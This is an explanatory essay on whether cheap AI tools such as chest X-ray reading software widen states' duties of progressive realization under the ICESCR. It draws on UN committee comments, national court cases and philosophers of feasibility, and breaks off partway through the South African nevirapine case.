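# When AI expands what is feasible, do obligations to provide it expand too?

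## What does progressive realization require of a state?

Progressive realization is a duty in international human rights law. It requires a state that cannot immediately secure rights such as those to health, education and housing to move as quickly and effectively as possible towards their full enjoyment. Its main source is the United Nations' 1966 treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (the Covenant), which has 173 states as parties (UN Geneva, 2026). Because the duty extends to the limit of a state's resources, a fall in the price of a service can change how much of it the state owes. Artificial intelligence (AI) may lower the price of diagnosis, tutoring and translation.

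Suppose a rural district has an X-ray machine and a technician to run it, but no radiologist. A driver takes the chest images to the provincial capital once a week, and the reports can take a month to come back. By then some patients with tuberculosis have gone home untreated. The health ministry can fairly argue that the country trains few radiologists and that it cannot pay one to move there. Then software becomes available that can read chest X-rays on the spot for a small fee per image. Does the ministry now owe these patients something it did not owe them last year?

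### The wording of article 2(1)

Article 2(1) of the Covenant sets out the duty of progressive realization. The standard reading is *General comment No. 3* (1990), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee, a panel of eighteen independent experts, monitors how states carry out the treaty and publishes its interpretations as general comments.

Each state undertakes "to take steps", which the French text gives as "to act" and the Spanish as "to adopt measures". The Committee cited both versions to support its reading that a lack of money may delay the results but does not excuse a state from starting. Steps must come within a reasonably short time after the treaty takes effect for the state, and they must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". Advertising the same radiologist's post every year at a salary nobody will accept would probably not meet this standard.

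The state must act "to the maximum of its available resources", which the Committee interprets as including help available from abroad as well as the state's own resources. Even a state whose resources are plainly inadequate must try to secure the widest possible enjoyment of the rights, monitor who goes without them, and protect vulnerable people through relatively low-cost, targeted programmes.

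In a later statement, *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007), the Committee listed what it would consider when a state blames a backward step on a shortage of resources. The list includes the country's level of development, a recession, and competing claims such as a natural disaster or a war. It also includes whether the state "had sought to identify low-cost options", which bears directly on the district. That criterion applies only to backward steps, and it creates no general duty to buy whatever is cheapest. Still, it is hard to see why a state that must look for low-cost options before it cuts a service could ignore them when it decides whether to start one.

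The words "achieving progressively" give states time. The Committee called them "a necessary flexibility device" because no country can fully secure all these rights in a short period. But it also said that this flexibility does not make the duty meaningless, and that the Covenant's purpose obliges states to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible" towards full realization. Speed and effectiveness are separate requirements, so a ministry could spend heavily and quickly on couriers for X-ray films and still fail on effectiveness if a better method were within its reach.

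Article 2(1) also requires states to act through "international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical". The Committee considers cooperation for development an obligation of all states, particularly those able to help others. A rich state that helped the district obtain and test the software would be giving technical assistance.

The state may use "all appropriate means". Each government chooses its own, and the Committee does not favour either socialist or capitalist economies. But the Committee expects a government to explain why it considers its choice the most appropriate, and it makes the final judgement on whether the government has done enough.

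### Duties that do not wait

Some obligations under the Covenant apply in full from the start. The clearest is the ban on discrimination in article 2(2), which covers race, sex, language, religion, property and other status. The Committee applied this ban to budgets in its *General Comment No. 14* (2000), on the right to health. Even without an openly discriminatory rule, spending can discriminate if it favours expensive curative services for a privileged few over primary care that would reach far more people. If the ministry bought the software for hospitals in the capital and left the district with its weekly driver, it would have to defend that choice under the ban on discrimination before the question of progress arose.

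The Committee also holds that every state has a minimum core obligation to secure, as a priority, at least the essential level of each right. A state where a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling is, on the face of it, in breach.

The Committee has been inconsistent on whether poverty can excuse such a breach. In 1990 it accepted the excuse if the state could show that it had made every effort to use all its resources to meet its core obligations first. In 2000 it wrote that a state cannot justify failing to meet the core obligations of the right to health "under any circumstances whatsoever". In a 2007 statement it returned to its 1990 position. The United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the right to health, an independent expert, took the stricter view in a 2014 report.

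The disagreement matters when a technology becomes cheap. On the 1990 reading, a state can then no longer cite lack of money as an excuse for not providing it. On the strict reading, lack of money was never an excuse, so the lower price makes an existing duty easier to meet.

An X-ray reading is not clearly part of the core. General Comment 14's core list covers non-discriminatory access to health facilities, food, water, sanitation, essential drugs, fair distribution of services and a national health plan. It puts measures against epidemic and endemic diseases, which would include tuberculosis, in a separate list of duties "of comparable priority", and the no-excuses rule refers only to the core list.

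A state must also avoid retrogressive measures, which reduce people's existing enjoyment of a right. The Committee presumes that such measures are impermissible unless the state can justify them. *Litigation on the Progressive Realisation of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (Casla, Ponce and colleagues, 2025) collects the conditions that UN bodies have set for that justification. Among other things, the measure must be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and must leave the core of the right intact. The paper's main example is *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017). In 2013 the authorities in Madrid sold about 4,800 apartments and other properties to investment companies during an economic crisis, while demand for social housing was rising. The Committee found a violation because Spain had not convincingly explained why the sale was necessary. By the same logic,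 a ministry that brought in X-ray software and then dismissed the radiologists in its other districts would have to show that patients there had lost nothing, or justify the loss.

Lawyers also sort a state's duties by the conduct they require. A state must respect a right by not interfering with it, protect it by stopping private parties from interfering, and fulfil it by adopting the laws, budgets and services needed to put it into practice. In its comment on health, the Committee includes control over the marketing of medical equipment among the duties to protect. The ministry therefore has a duty to act as soon as the software is available, even if it never buys a licence, because private clinics may buy one and their patients need protection from a bad product.

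Fulfilment includes a duty to provide the service directly when people cannot obtain it themselves for reasons beyond their control. The district's patients fit that description well enough, but this part of the duty depends on resources more than any other.

### What counts as providing health care

General Comment 14 also requires health facilities, goods and services to be available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality. How exactly these elements apply depends on conditions in the country.

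Availability means enough working facilities, staff and essential drugs, and the Committee expressly includes trained professionals on domestically competitive pay. Software may take over the reading of an image, but the district still needs the technician, electricity, and someone who can treat what the image shows. Accessibility requires freedom from discrimination, safe physical reach (including in rural areas), affordability, and access to information. The software improves physical reach because it brings the reading to the patient, but a fee passed on to poor households would make care less affordable.

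To be acceptable, a service must respect medical ethics, confidentiality and the culture of the people it serves. It must also be of good quality, which means scientifically and medically appropriate, with skilled personnel and scientifically approved equipment. The ministry therefore has no added obligation to provide a cheap tool that nobody has validated on patients like those in the district. The four elements apply together, and a state cannot trade one for another to save money.

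A passage in the same comment favours the patients. The Committee wrote that the duty to control diseases includes efforts to "make available relevant technologies", but it did not name any technologies or say how soon a state must adopt them.

### Who checks, and with what authority

General comments do not bind states as the treaty does. GI-ESCR, a non-governmental organisation that follows the Committee, calls them "authoritative guidance" in its *2024 Yearbook of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, and much of their force comes from the courts that rely on them. In *Grootboom* (2000), a case about some 900 people in an informal settlement, the Constitutional Court of South Africa followed the Committee's reading of progressive realization although South Africa had not yet ratified the Covenant. The International Court of Justice also invoked the Committee's work in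 its advisory opinion on climate change (UN Geneva, 2025).

In the routine form of review, governments report to the Committee at intervals on what they have done, and it replies with concluding observations. In February 2026 it adopted observations on Australia, Georgia, Kenya and Uruguay, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026).

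Individuals can complain under the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2008), a separate treaty that only 31 states have joined. A complainant must normally exhaust domestic remedies and then file within a year. Under Article 8(4), the Committee reviews "the reasonableness of the steps taken" by the state, bearing in mind that a state may choose among a range of policies. In its 2007 statement, the Committee had already listed some of the factors it would weigh, including how concrete the steps were, how long they took, and whether they put the people at greatest risk first. GI-ESCR's *Individual Communication Guide* describes the task as deciding whether the state can reasonably justify what it did or did not do.

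The Committee then issues its views, which have less force than a judgment, though the state must give them "due consideration" and answer in writing within six months. There is also little case law on health or education. Casla and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of the Committee's decisions concern Spain, most of them about housing.

National courts can go further because they can issue orders. The weight they give the Committee varies, sometimes within one country. Spain's Supreme Court held in 2023 that decisions of treaty bodies whose mandate Spain has accepted are binding on Spanish authorities, but Spanish courts have ruled both ways on this for years.

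### Three ways a duty can grow

When technology improves, a state's duty under progressive realization could grow because the minimum core rises, because the state must achieve more with the same resources, or because full realization becomes a more distant goal. Each of these would have quite different legal consequences.

If the minimum core rises, a service that used to be desirable becomes essential. The Committee already allows part of the core to change over time, since the duty to supply essential drugs follows a World Health Organization programme "as from time to time defined". It made no such provision for diagnosis in 2000. X-ray reading would enter the core only if the Committee or some other recognised body accepted it as part of essential primary care; a low price would not be enough. A state without the service would then be presumptively in breach and would have to prove that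 it had made every effort, if the law allowed it an excuse at all.

The existing standard already requires a state to achieve more with the same resources when it can. This follows from the words "maximum" and "effectively", and the United Nations' *Limburg Principles* (1987), which a group of legal experts drew up, make explicit that the duty exists independently of any increase in resources and "requires effective use of resources available". Suppose the ministry spends 100,000 a year on 10,000 X-ray readings, at 10 each. If an equally good reading comes to cost 2, the same money buys 50,000. A ministry that kept buying 10,000 readings at the old price would have taken nothing away from anyone, but it would no longer be moving as effectively as it could. The Covenant leaves it wide discretion, so it need not buy all 50,000. It might buy 10,000 for 20,000 and spend the other 80,000 on nurses.

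Full realization can move further away because the treaty defines some of its end points by what is possible. Article 12 recognises a right to the "highest attainable" standard of health, and article 11 a right to the continuous improvement of living conditions; article 15 adds the right to science, the subject of the Committee's General Comment 25. When medicine can achieve more, the end point shifts. Casla and colleagues compare full realization to a compass rather than a finish line, which suits a goal of this kind. A state does not break the treaty merely because the goal has moved, but its plans and benchmarks go out of date. In General Comment 14, however, the Committee tied "highest attainable" to the state's available resources as well as to the individual's biology. To that extent the end point differs between countries, and an invention that a country cannot afford moves it less.

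The goal of full realization and a state's current duties can grow separately. An expensive new gene therapy may make full realization more distant without changing what a poor state must do this year. Cheap software for a task that good hospitals already perform doesn't change the goal, but it increases what a state must provide with a given budget.

The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a regional treaty, the European Social Charter, makes a related separation. In two complaints against Finland, decided in 2014 and 2022, it held that a benefit below the adequate minimum does not automatically breach a state's duty to raise social security progressively. Luis Jimena Quesada, the committee's president in 2014, disagreed. He thought it incoherent to credit a state with progress while its benefits remained below the minimum.

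### Is the doctrine too vague to enforce?

Critics have long objected that nobody can enforce a duty with no deadline, no fixed amount and a moving end point, and that a judge who tried would be rewriting the budget. While states were negotiating the Optional Protocol, Canada and the United States argued, according to the UN Human Rights Council, that these rights were difficult to adjudicate without interfering in governments' decisions on resources, because they are realized progressively. South Africa maintained that courts could decide all of these rights. Around the same time, the lawyers Stewart and Dennis questioned in *Justiciability of Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights* whether there should be an international complaints procedure at all.

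Complaints have been possible since the protocol entered into force in 2013, which settled the formal question but left the practical one open. Even the UN Special Rapporteur, who declared the general debate over in 2014, conceded that progressive duties to fulfil needed further analysis before anyone could call them enforceable.

Casla and colleagues give the most developed recent reply, though they also concede that they found only a few examples of courts or treaty bodies applying progressive realization in individual cases, and then only in part. Most successful claims concern interference, such as forced evictions, or retrogressive measures. They argue that courts can still enforce the more definite parts of the duty. For example, a judge can ask whether the government has a plan even if the judge cannot say how many clinics the country should have. Since 2002, Colombia's Constitutional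 Court has required the government to have a plan, to aim it at the effective enjoyment of the right, and to involve the people affected in making it. In 2008 the same court ordered universal health coverage by 2010, and allowed the government to miss the date only if it set a new one and justified the change convincingly.

Judges can also rule against a state for delay. In 2024 Nepal's Supreme Court told the government to amend its 1996 mental health policy, on the principle that a state cannot postpone constitutional social rights indefinitely. Legislatures can also set the numerical targets that the treaty lacks. Ecuador's constitution required health spending to rise by at least 0.5 per cent of national income a year until it reached 4 per cent.

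Juli Ponce has proposed a formula for the care that a public authority owes, c = p × D, under which it should spend at least as much on precautions as the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. If 2 per cent of the district's patients had tuberculosis that a late report would leave untreated, and the ministry put the harm at 5,000 per case, it should be ready to spend at least 100 per patient to prevent it. People would dispute both figures, but a ministry that had to produce them could no longer simply say that it lacked the money.

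According to Casla and colleagues, judges give a state little discretion when only one or a few measures would satisfy a duty, and much more when many would. A claim that a ministry must buy a particular piece of software is therefore weak, since the ministry can point to couriers, telemedicine or training as alternatives. The law also has a presumption and a burden of proof for cases where a state goes backwards, but neither is as settled for cases where it stands still, as a ministry does when it ignores a cheap new tool.

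A 2024 ruling by Brazil's Federal Supreme Court comes closest to closing that gap. The court held that judges may, in exceptional circumstances, order the government to supply medicines that the public health system does not cover. In those cases, judges can examine whether the state arbitrarily refused to add a medicine to the public list, took unreasonably long to decide, or never addressed the question. The district's patients could likewise complain that their ministry never looked into the software or took years to decide on it.

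## Does becoming able to help create a duty to help?

Discussions of this question usually start from the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers often trace to Immanuel Kant. It means that someone who cannot do a thing has no duty to do it. The health ministry with no radiologist to send was in effect relying on this principle. It could not provide prompt X-ray reports in the district, so it did not owe them.

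Software that reads the images takes that excuse away, but the ministry's new ability doesn't by itself create a duty. Inferring the duty from the ability would reverse the principle. In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood gives the example that Australia could invade Tuvalu, yet nobody infers that it should. His later paper, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, explains that the principle rules out infeasible acts as things we ought to do and leaves feasible ones only as candidates.

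Ability may not even count in favour of an act. According to Southwood, the political philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith suggest that an agent has some reason to choose the more feasible of two options. In response, Southwood asks us to imagine a dictatorship that could carry out either of two equally horrendous genocides, one slightly more easily than the other. Surely the regime has no reason to commit the easier one just because it is easier.

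Any new duty the ministry has must come from something other than the software, most likely a claim that the patients already had but that nobody could meet before.

### Singer on distant strangers

The best-known argument of this type is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during the refugee crisis in East Bengal. Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. On Singer's view, we have the same duty to help a starving refugee on another continent.

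Peter Singer thought that distance had never mattered in itself. But he accepted that it might once have mattered in practice, because people can often judge a neighbour's needs better than a stranger's and may be better placed to meet them. That could have justified more concern for the poor of one's own town than for famine victims in India. By 1972, he wrote, "instant communication and swift transportation" had changed the situation, since relief organisations could direct aid through expert observers in famine-prone areas. In *Outsiders* (2004), he still allowed that distance can affect how certain we are that help will reach the right person and do some good, and therefore what we ought to do.

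Singer's principle already contains a moral premise, that we ought to prevent bad outcomes when doing so requires only a small sacrifice, so his argument does not derive "ought" from "can" alone. In his view, people already had this duty, and aircraft and telephones made it possible to act on it in Bengal. Someone who believes that we owe strangers nothing except to leave them alone has no reason to change that view when flights become faster.

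Singer's conclusion is also about what the giver should do. People may have a duty to support famine relief even if no particular refugee has a right to their money. An argument from human rights has to start with the person in need.

### The argument in five premises

For a service such as X-ray reading, that argument runs as follows:

1. A person has a standing claim to some good, such as treatment for tuberculosis, and the claim is unmet.
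2. A new means would meet the claim, or a definite part of it.
3. Someone could provide that means at a reasonable cost.
4. The same resources have no better use.
5. An identified duty-bearer is responsible for meeting the claim and is able to provide the means.

If all five are true, the duty-bearer ought to provide the new means or something that meets the claim at least as well. An invention can supply the means, and a fall in price can make the cost reasonable. Neither can establish that anyone has a claim or who has the duty to meet it, so an argument that cheap AI creates new obligations needs separate grounds for both.

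### Can there be a right to what nobody can provide?

The political theorist Maurice Cranston thought that becoming able to help does not create a duty to help. He argued that traditional civil and political rights were easy to institute because they mostly require others "to leave a man alone". Economic and social rights were different, because governments in parts of Asia, Africa and South America, where industrialisation had hardly begun, could not reasonably be asked to provide social security and paid holidays for millions of people. According to the summary in *What Human Rights Mean* (Beitz 2003), Cranston concluded that much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was philosophically fraudulent.

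The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen answered him directly in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004). Sen asks why a right should have to be completely feasible when we recognise it in order to work towards realising it, if necessary by making more things feasible. He considers it a misuse of "ought implies can" to deny that a claim is a right because nobody can yet fully meet it. Taking such a claim seriously partly means asking what would make it possible to meet, such as a new institution.

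Sen also argues that Cranston's test would rule out the rights Cranston wanted to keep. No state can guarantee that everyone will be left alone, as the attacks of September 2001 had recently shown. Cranston could reply that a government can at least refrain from assaulting its own citizens at no cost, but most people expect their right to security to include police and courts, which are expensive.

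Cheap technology narrows this disagreement, because Cranston's objection from cost no longer applies to prompt X-ray reports once the ministry can afford them. The two still disagree about the years before. Cranston's view implies that patients then had no right to prompt reports for the ministry to neglect, while Sen's implies that the ministry should have been trying to change the circumstances that kept it from providing them. I think most readers would side with Sen, because otherwise a government could avoid duties by staying incapable. Southwood mentions a borrower who burns a valuable first edition of Newton's *Principia* and so cannot return it. Few people would excuse the borrower on the ground that "ought implies can".

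In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) separates two questions: what an agent ought to bring about if it were feasible, and what the agent ought to do under the constraints it faces now. The answer to the first stays the same while a service is infeasible, which offers a way to describe a claim to a service that no one can yet provide. That answer also helps people choose among the options they have now and prepares them to act when the best one becomes available.

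Southwood finds this too lenient. Saying that a perfectly just world would have no offshore detention centres for asylum seekers is much milder than saying that Australia is failing in its duty by keeping them open this week. He suggests that an infeasible demand is useless for deciding what to do but may still be a fair basis for criticism. For example, it is useless to tell the ministry to produce a radiologist by Friday, but the patients may reasonably blame it for having none.

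A claim that existed before a technology was invented can hardly have been a claim to that technology. Nobody in 1850 had an unmet claim to a chest X-ray, since Wilhelm Röntgen did not discover X-rays until 1895. The philosopher James Nickel, in *Making Sense of Human Rights* (2007), treats human rights as standards for the present age. One of his tests for a proposed right is whether most countries could now realize it, so the list of rights can grow as countries become richer or tools become cheaper. John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, similarly holds that people's interests ground a right only if the resulting duties are feasible in their society and period. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medicine, calling the threshold of care movable.

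This flexibility means that the first premise may exclude very little. If the standing claim is as broad as "the highest attainable standard of health", almost any medical invention will fall under it, and whether there is a duty to provide the invention will depend mostly on the other four premises.

### Indispensable or merely useful

A common way to defend a right is to show that another right, which people already accept, depends on it. Nickel calls this a linkage argument. For example, citizens who live three days' walk from the nearest polling station cannot use their right to vote, so anyone who accepts that right has to accept some claim to a polling station within reach.

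The strength of the conclusion depends on how much the accepted right needs the further thing. If the right cannot be realized without it, anyone committed to the right is also committed to the further thing. If it is only useful, that is a reason to provide it, but it has to be weighed against every other way of achieving the same end. Nickel adds that the link between the two varies with how well a country implements its rights. For example, a country that wants a turnout of 30 per cent needs fewer polling stations than one that wants 90 per cent.

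The longest-running dispute of this sort is about the internet. In a 2012 *New York Times* article, *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right*, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, argued that technology enables rights and is not a right itself. He noted that it was once hard to make a living without a horse, but the important right was to make a living, and a right to a horse would have focused on the wrong thing. He found the case somewhat stronger for making internet access a civil right, which a country grants by law.

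Merten Reglitz took the other side in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020). He argued that people now need the internet to use their freedoms of speech, information and assembly effectively. Where political debate and organisation have moved online, people without access have far less opportunity to take part than others. He concluded that access is itself a human right, and that public authorities should provide it free to those who cannot afford it. In a 2023 article he extended the argument to social and economic rights.

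Cerf's horse example shows that we should describe a right by what it protects, but some people may still have had a claim to a horse. If a carter needed a horse to earn a living, and somebody had a duty to secure that living, the carter had a claim to one until lorries arrived. Reglitz can accept this, because the right he defends also depends on other rights and would end if something replaced the internet.

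The remaining question, how much a person can still do offline, is largely factual, and the answer depends on what other people do. In 1995 a citizen without an internet connection missed little, because newspapers, petitions and government offices still worked on paper. As each moves online, that citizen loses an alternative. Wide adoption can therefore make a useful technology indispensable, and a government that closes its service counters helps create its own duty to connect people.

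X-ray software is not yet indispensable, because the ministry can still use couriers and telemedicine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, likewise doubt that AI is yet necessary for human rights in most of its standard uses, though they also accept claims to a technology that is only the best feasible means. The five-premise argument does not require the software to be indispensable. Its conclusion lets the ministry choose anything that works equally well, but a tool that is only useful can still remove a government's excuse for providing nothing.

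### What "feasible" means

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and a historical context. The claim "AI diagnosis is feasible" is therefore incomplete until it specifies who would provide it and in what circumstances, since it may be true of a teaching hospital this year but false of a clinic with four hours of electricity a day.

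They propose a categorical test and a comparative one. As Gilabert later explains them, the categorical test asks whether an outcome conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. For example, strikers cannot win every worker in a country a wage above the national average. The comparative test concerns soft constraints, which are economic, political or cultural. These can change, and they make success more or less likely without ruling it out. The strikers may be able to win a rise of either 10 or 20 per cent, but if they are desperately poor and unlikely to get 20, they have good reason to ask for 10.

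Gilabert advises against using a cut-off to turn such probabilities into a simple yes or no. Suppose a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try. The chance is 1 in 52, but you still ought to draw a card. If trying a tool takes few resources and failure would leave nobody worse off, a ministry can't dismiss it merely because it will probably fail.

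Success also has several stages, and price affects only some of them. An agent has to decide to act, carry it out, and get the intended result. A ministry might buy the software easily and then find that clinic staff do not trust it.

Southwood thinks all the main accounts of feasibility fail. Some theorists define the feasible as what we can achieve without undue burden, but he replies that whether a thing is too burdensome and whether it can be done are different questions. Others define it by how likely an agent would be to succeed if it tried. Southwood once defended a version of this view, but now points to cases where the agent cannot try. He imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot enter the water to save someone. Phelps would succeed if he tried, yet many people would deny that the rescue is feasible for him. Gilabert tries to meet this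 objection in a 2017 definition that requires the agent to be able to try.

A third approach defines the feasible as what is possible with our present resources, including technology and institutions. Southwood objects that this counts flukes as feasible, such as winning ten lotteries in a day. He also doubts that any account designed for single agents works for politics. Each member of a group may be able to do their part even though the group cannot work together, which is a common problem in health systems.

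Southwood himself proposes that we talk about feasibility to sort out which actions are fit for practical deliberation. If he is right, working X-ray software gives the ministry another option to consider but doesn't settle whether to take it. Even this modest result matters, because Southwood also finds that people often misjudge what is feasible. They call something infeasible because it is unlikely or because they disapprove of it. They also confuse it with a more restricted version. For example, a carbon-neutral economy seems impossible to someone who is picturing one without higher petrol prices. Similarly, a minister who says that prompt reports are impossible may mean only that they are impossible at radiologists' present salary.

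Even when helping is feasible, people differ widely on how much sacrifice a duty to help can reasonably demand. Singer would have us give until we sacrifice something of comparable moral importance, and most of his critics would stop far earlier. A fall in price strengthens the argument for a duty on nearly every view, because an act that was too much to ask at 10 per image may be a small demand at 2. But non-financial burdens also count, since the patients may lose some privacy and some will receive a wrong result.

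### Better uses, now and later

A cheap and effective tool may still be the wrong purchase. If the district has run out of tuberculosis drugs, faster diagnosis only lets patients learn sooner that they are ill. The ministry should buy drugs first, even if the software is cheap, because even a small sum would do more good if spent on drugs.

The comparison also has to include what each option would make possible later. Gilabert argues that agents sometimes have "dynamic duties", duties to change their circumstances so that a desirable outcome becomes achievable. Workers expanded their own abilities in this way when they campaigned for the vote and then used it to win limits on working hours. It can be right to accept a worse option now if it makes a much better one achievable later.

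Suppose the ministry can afford only one of two projects. Extra couriers would bring 8,000 prompt reports a year. Reliable electricity and a digital X-ray machine would bring only 5,000 a year at first, but after two years they might allow the district to use reading software and produce 20,000. Let *p* be the probability that the software then works well there. Over five years the couriers yield 40,000 reports. The expected yield of the other project is:

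2 × 5,000 + 3 × [20,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*)] = 25,000 + 45,000*p*

The second project comes out ahead if *p* is greater than one third. At even odds it yields 47,500.

Gilabert would not base the choice on arithmetic alone. Some of the 3,000 people a year who miss a prompt report in the first two years will not be alive to benefit later. An intermediate stage can also become permanent. Where nobody can estimate *p*, he suggests rules for choice under uncertainty. If the stakes are extremely high, for example, it may be best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that ignorance is a soft constraint, and that we may have a duty to reduce it. For the ministry, that could mean running a small trial before committing to either project.

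Dynamic duties also partly address the worry about lazy governments, because a state that cannot yet use a technology may already be at fault for doing nothing to prepare for it.

### Whose duty is it?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill challenges the last premise most strongly. She complains that writers on rights often assert universal claims to goods and services without connecting the claimants to anyone with a specific obligation to provide them. Supporters of welfare rights reply that institutions can make the connection. O'Neill answers that they must, and that "if they are not there is no right".

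Sen replies that a right can also give rise to what Kant called imperfect obligations, which are real but loosely specified. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to reports at the time, many neighbours watched from their apartments without helping, though the *New York Times* later acknowledged that those reports exaggerated the number of witnesses. Sen finds three separate wrongs: Genovese lost her life and her freedom from assault, the murderer broke a perfect obligation, and the bystanders failed in an imperfect obligation to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give.

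O'Neill's objection has less force against a state that has joined the Covenant, because the treaty names the state as duty-bearer. It is a bigger problem for everyone else, and cheap technology can make it worse. When only a government could train and pay a radiologist, it was fairly clear whom patients should petition. Once a charity, a foreign donor or a software company could provide the readings for a small sum, many parties can help and none is the obvious one to ask. Each can then wait for the others to act, as the neighbours are supposed to have done.

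Sen's imperfect obligation still applies to all of them. It requires anyone who can do something effective to think seriously about doing it, but not necessarily to buy anything, because they may decide that other duties come first. Together with Southwood's account, this suggests that the most reliable effect of a new ability is that a government must examine an option it could previously dismiss. The Brazilian ruling on unlisted medicines also implies this.

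### From possible to required

Critics of modern medicine doubt that anyone goes through these steps. They describe a "technological imperative" by which a procedure becomes available, then usual, then expected, and finally obligatory, without anyone having argued for it. Bjørn Hofmann, a Norwegian philosopher of medicine, found many versions of this idea in the literature. In *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?* (2002), he singles out as important the version in which technology reduces our responsibility for our own actions. In *When means become ends*, he discusses the related charge that technology has turned from a means into an end in itself.

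John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra help explain how such a slide could happen. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), they identify six ways technology alters moral beliefs and practices. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, make new relationships possible, shift the burdens and expectations within a relationship, change the balance of power in it, and change how people perceive a situation. For example, a doctor who can message patients in the evening has a new option that takes little effort. Within a few years, patients may expect the message and feel neglected without it.

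This account describes how people come to believe they have duties, and those beliefs may be wrong. Sometimes the new expectation is sound, because people already had a claim to the help and it really has become easier to provide. In other cases the expectation has grown out of habit or marketing, and the technology does not do what people think it does.

Medicine offers many chances to make the second kind of mistake. In *Too much technology*, Hofmann (2015) lists beliefs that make people favour more technology: new is better than old, advanced is better than simple, and early detection is better than late. People think that a doctor who does not order a scan does not care. Each belief is true in some cases, which is perhaps why people rarely check whether it is true in the case at hand. A scan that finds a harmless abnormality can lead to unnecessary treatment.

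Public pressure does little to correct the error. Hofmann observes that patients who did not get a technology they should have had make the headlines, while those whom doctors diagnosed or treated unnecessarily are happy to have been "saved". A ministry that judged its X-ray software by complaints and letters of thanks would therefore tend to overrate it. To find out whether the software meets the patients' claim, the ministry would have to compare how many people recover with it and without it.

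## What happened to legal duties when earlier technologies became cheap?

South African courts have heard one case about a treatment the state could not afford to give everyone and another about a drug it could have had for free. Both were decided under section 27 of the constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to health care services and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realize that right progressively. The wording is close to the Covenant's, and the opposite results show fairly precisely how a low price affects such a duty.

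### Dialysis in Durban

Thiagraj Soobramoney was 41, unemployed and diabetic, and his kidneys had failed in 1996. Regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, could prolong his life but not cure him. He paid private clinics about R1,000 a session until his money ran out, then asked Addington, a state hospital in Durban, to treat him. Addington had 20 machines and gave priority to patients whose kidneys could recover. It treated people with chronic kidney failure only if they were eligible for a transplant, and his heart disease made him ineligible.

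Soobramoney relied on the right to life and on the constitution's ban on refusing anyone emergency treatment. In *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)*, the court's president, Arthur Chaskalson (1997), replied that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe, whereas Soobramoney would need dialysis two or three times a week for the rest of his life. His claim therefore had to rest on the ordinary right to health care, which depends on resources.

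Cost and scarcity counted against Soobramoney's claim. Dialysis twice a week cost the state about R60,000 a year per patient. The unit was treating 85 people with machines meant for about 60, and it had one nurse for every 4.5 patients instead of one for every 2.5. The provincial health department had overspent by R152 million the year before and expected to overspend by R700 million. Only about 30 per cent of patients with chronic kidney failure met the hospital's guidelines for dialysis. The court reasoned that whatever it gave Soobramoney it would have to give everyone in his position.

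He suggested getting more from the same equipment by keeping the unit open longer and paying overtime to nurses who were already moonlighting at other hospitals. Chaskalson answered that overtime costs money too, and that the machines were wearing out. The judges also considered a method that filters the blood inside the patient's abdomen. The fluids alone cost about R4,000 a month, and more than 60 per cent of the hospital's patients on this method had come to need a machine permanently.

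The court unanimously dismissed the claim. Chaskalson wrote that it would be slow to interfere with rational decisions that political and medical authorities had taken in good faith. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, warned that the judgment would be problematic if courts repeated its approach in later cases. Their concern is understandable, since nearly any health department can show that it has overspent.

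### Nevirapine at R10 a dose

In 2001 about 24 per cent of pregnant women in South Africa had HIV, and some 70,000 children a year caught the virus from their mothers. Nevirapine could prevent many of these infections with one tablet for the mother during labour and one dose for the baby within about three days of birth. In July 2000 the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, offered to supply the drug free for five years, and even without the offer it cost only about R10 a dose. A year of dialysis for Soobramoney would have cost as much as 6,000 doses.

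South Africa registered nevirapine for this purpose in April 2001, but the government limited its use in the public sector to 18 pilot sites, two in each province, which would serve about 10 per cent of the population. Private doctors could prescribe it as they saw fit, but state doctors outside the pilot sites could not. In August 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a movement of people with HIV and their supporters, went to court.

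The government's best argument was that providing the drug involved costs beyond its price. According to the University of Toronto's *Treatment Action Campaign v. Minister of Health*, ministers said the real costs lay in testing, counselling, administration and formula milk. The milk was needed because a baby who escapes infection at birth can still catch HIV through breastfeeding. Ministers also wanted more evidence on safety and drug resistance before they went further.

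In *Treatment Action Campaign v Minister of Health* (2001), High Court Judge Chris Botha accepted part of this. He thought pilot sites were a sensible precaution with a newly registered drug. But the known side effects came from long-term use, and one expert testified that a single dose could halve transmission. The main trial, in Uganda, had also involved mothers who breastfed and received no formula. An economist had compared the cost of a full prevention programme, including testing and counselling, with the cost of treating infected children during their short lives. Prevention with nevirapine saved R179 per pregnancy if the mothers breastfed and R341 if they used substitute milk.

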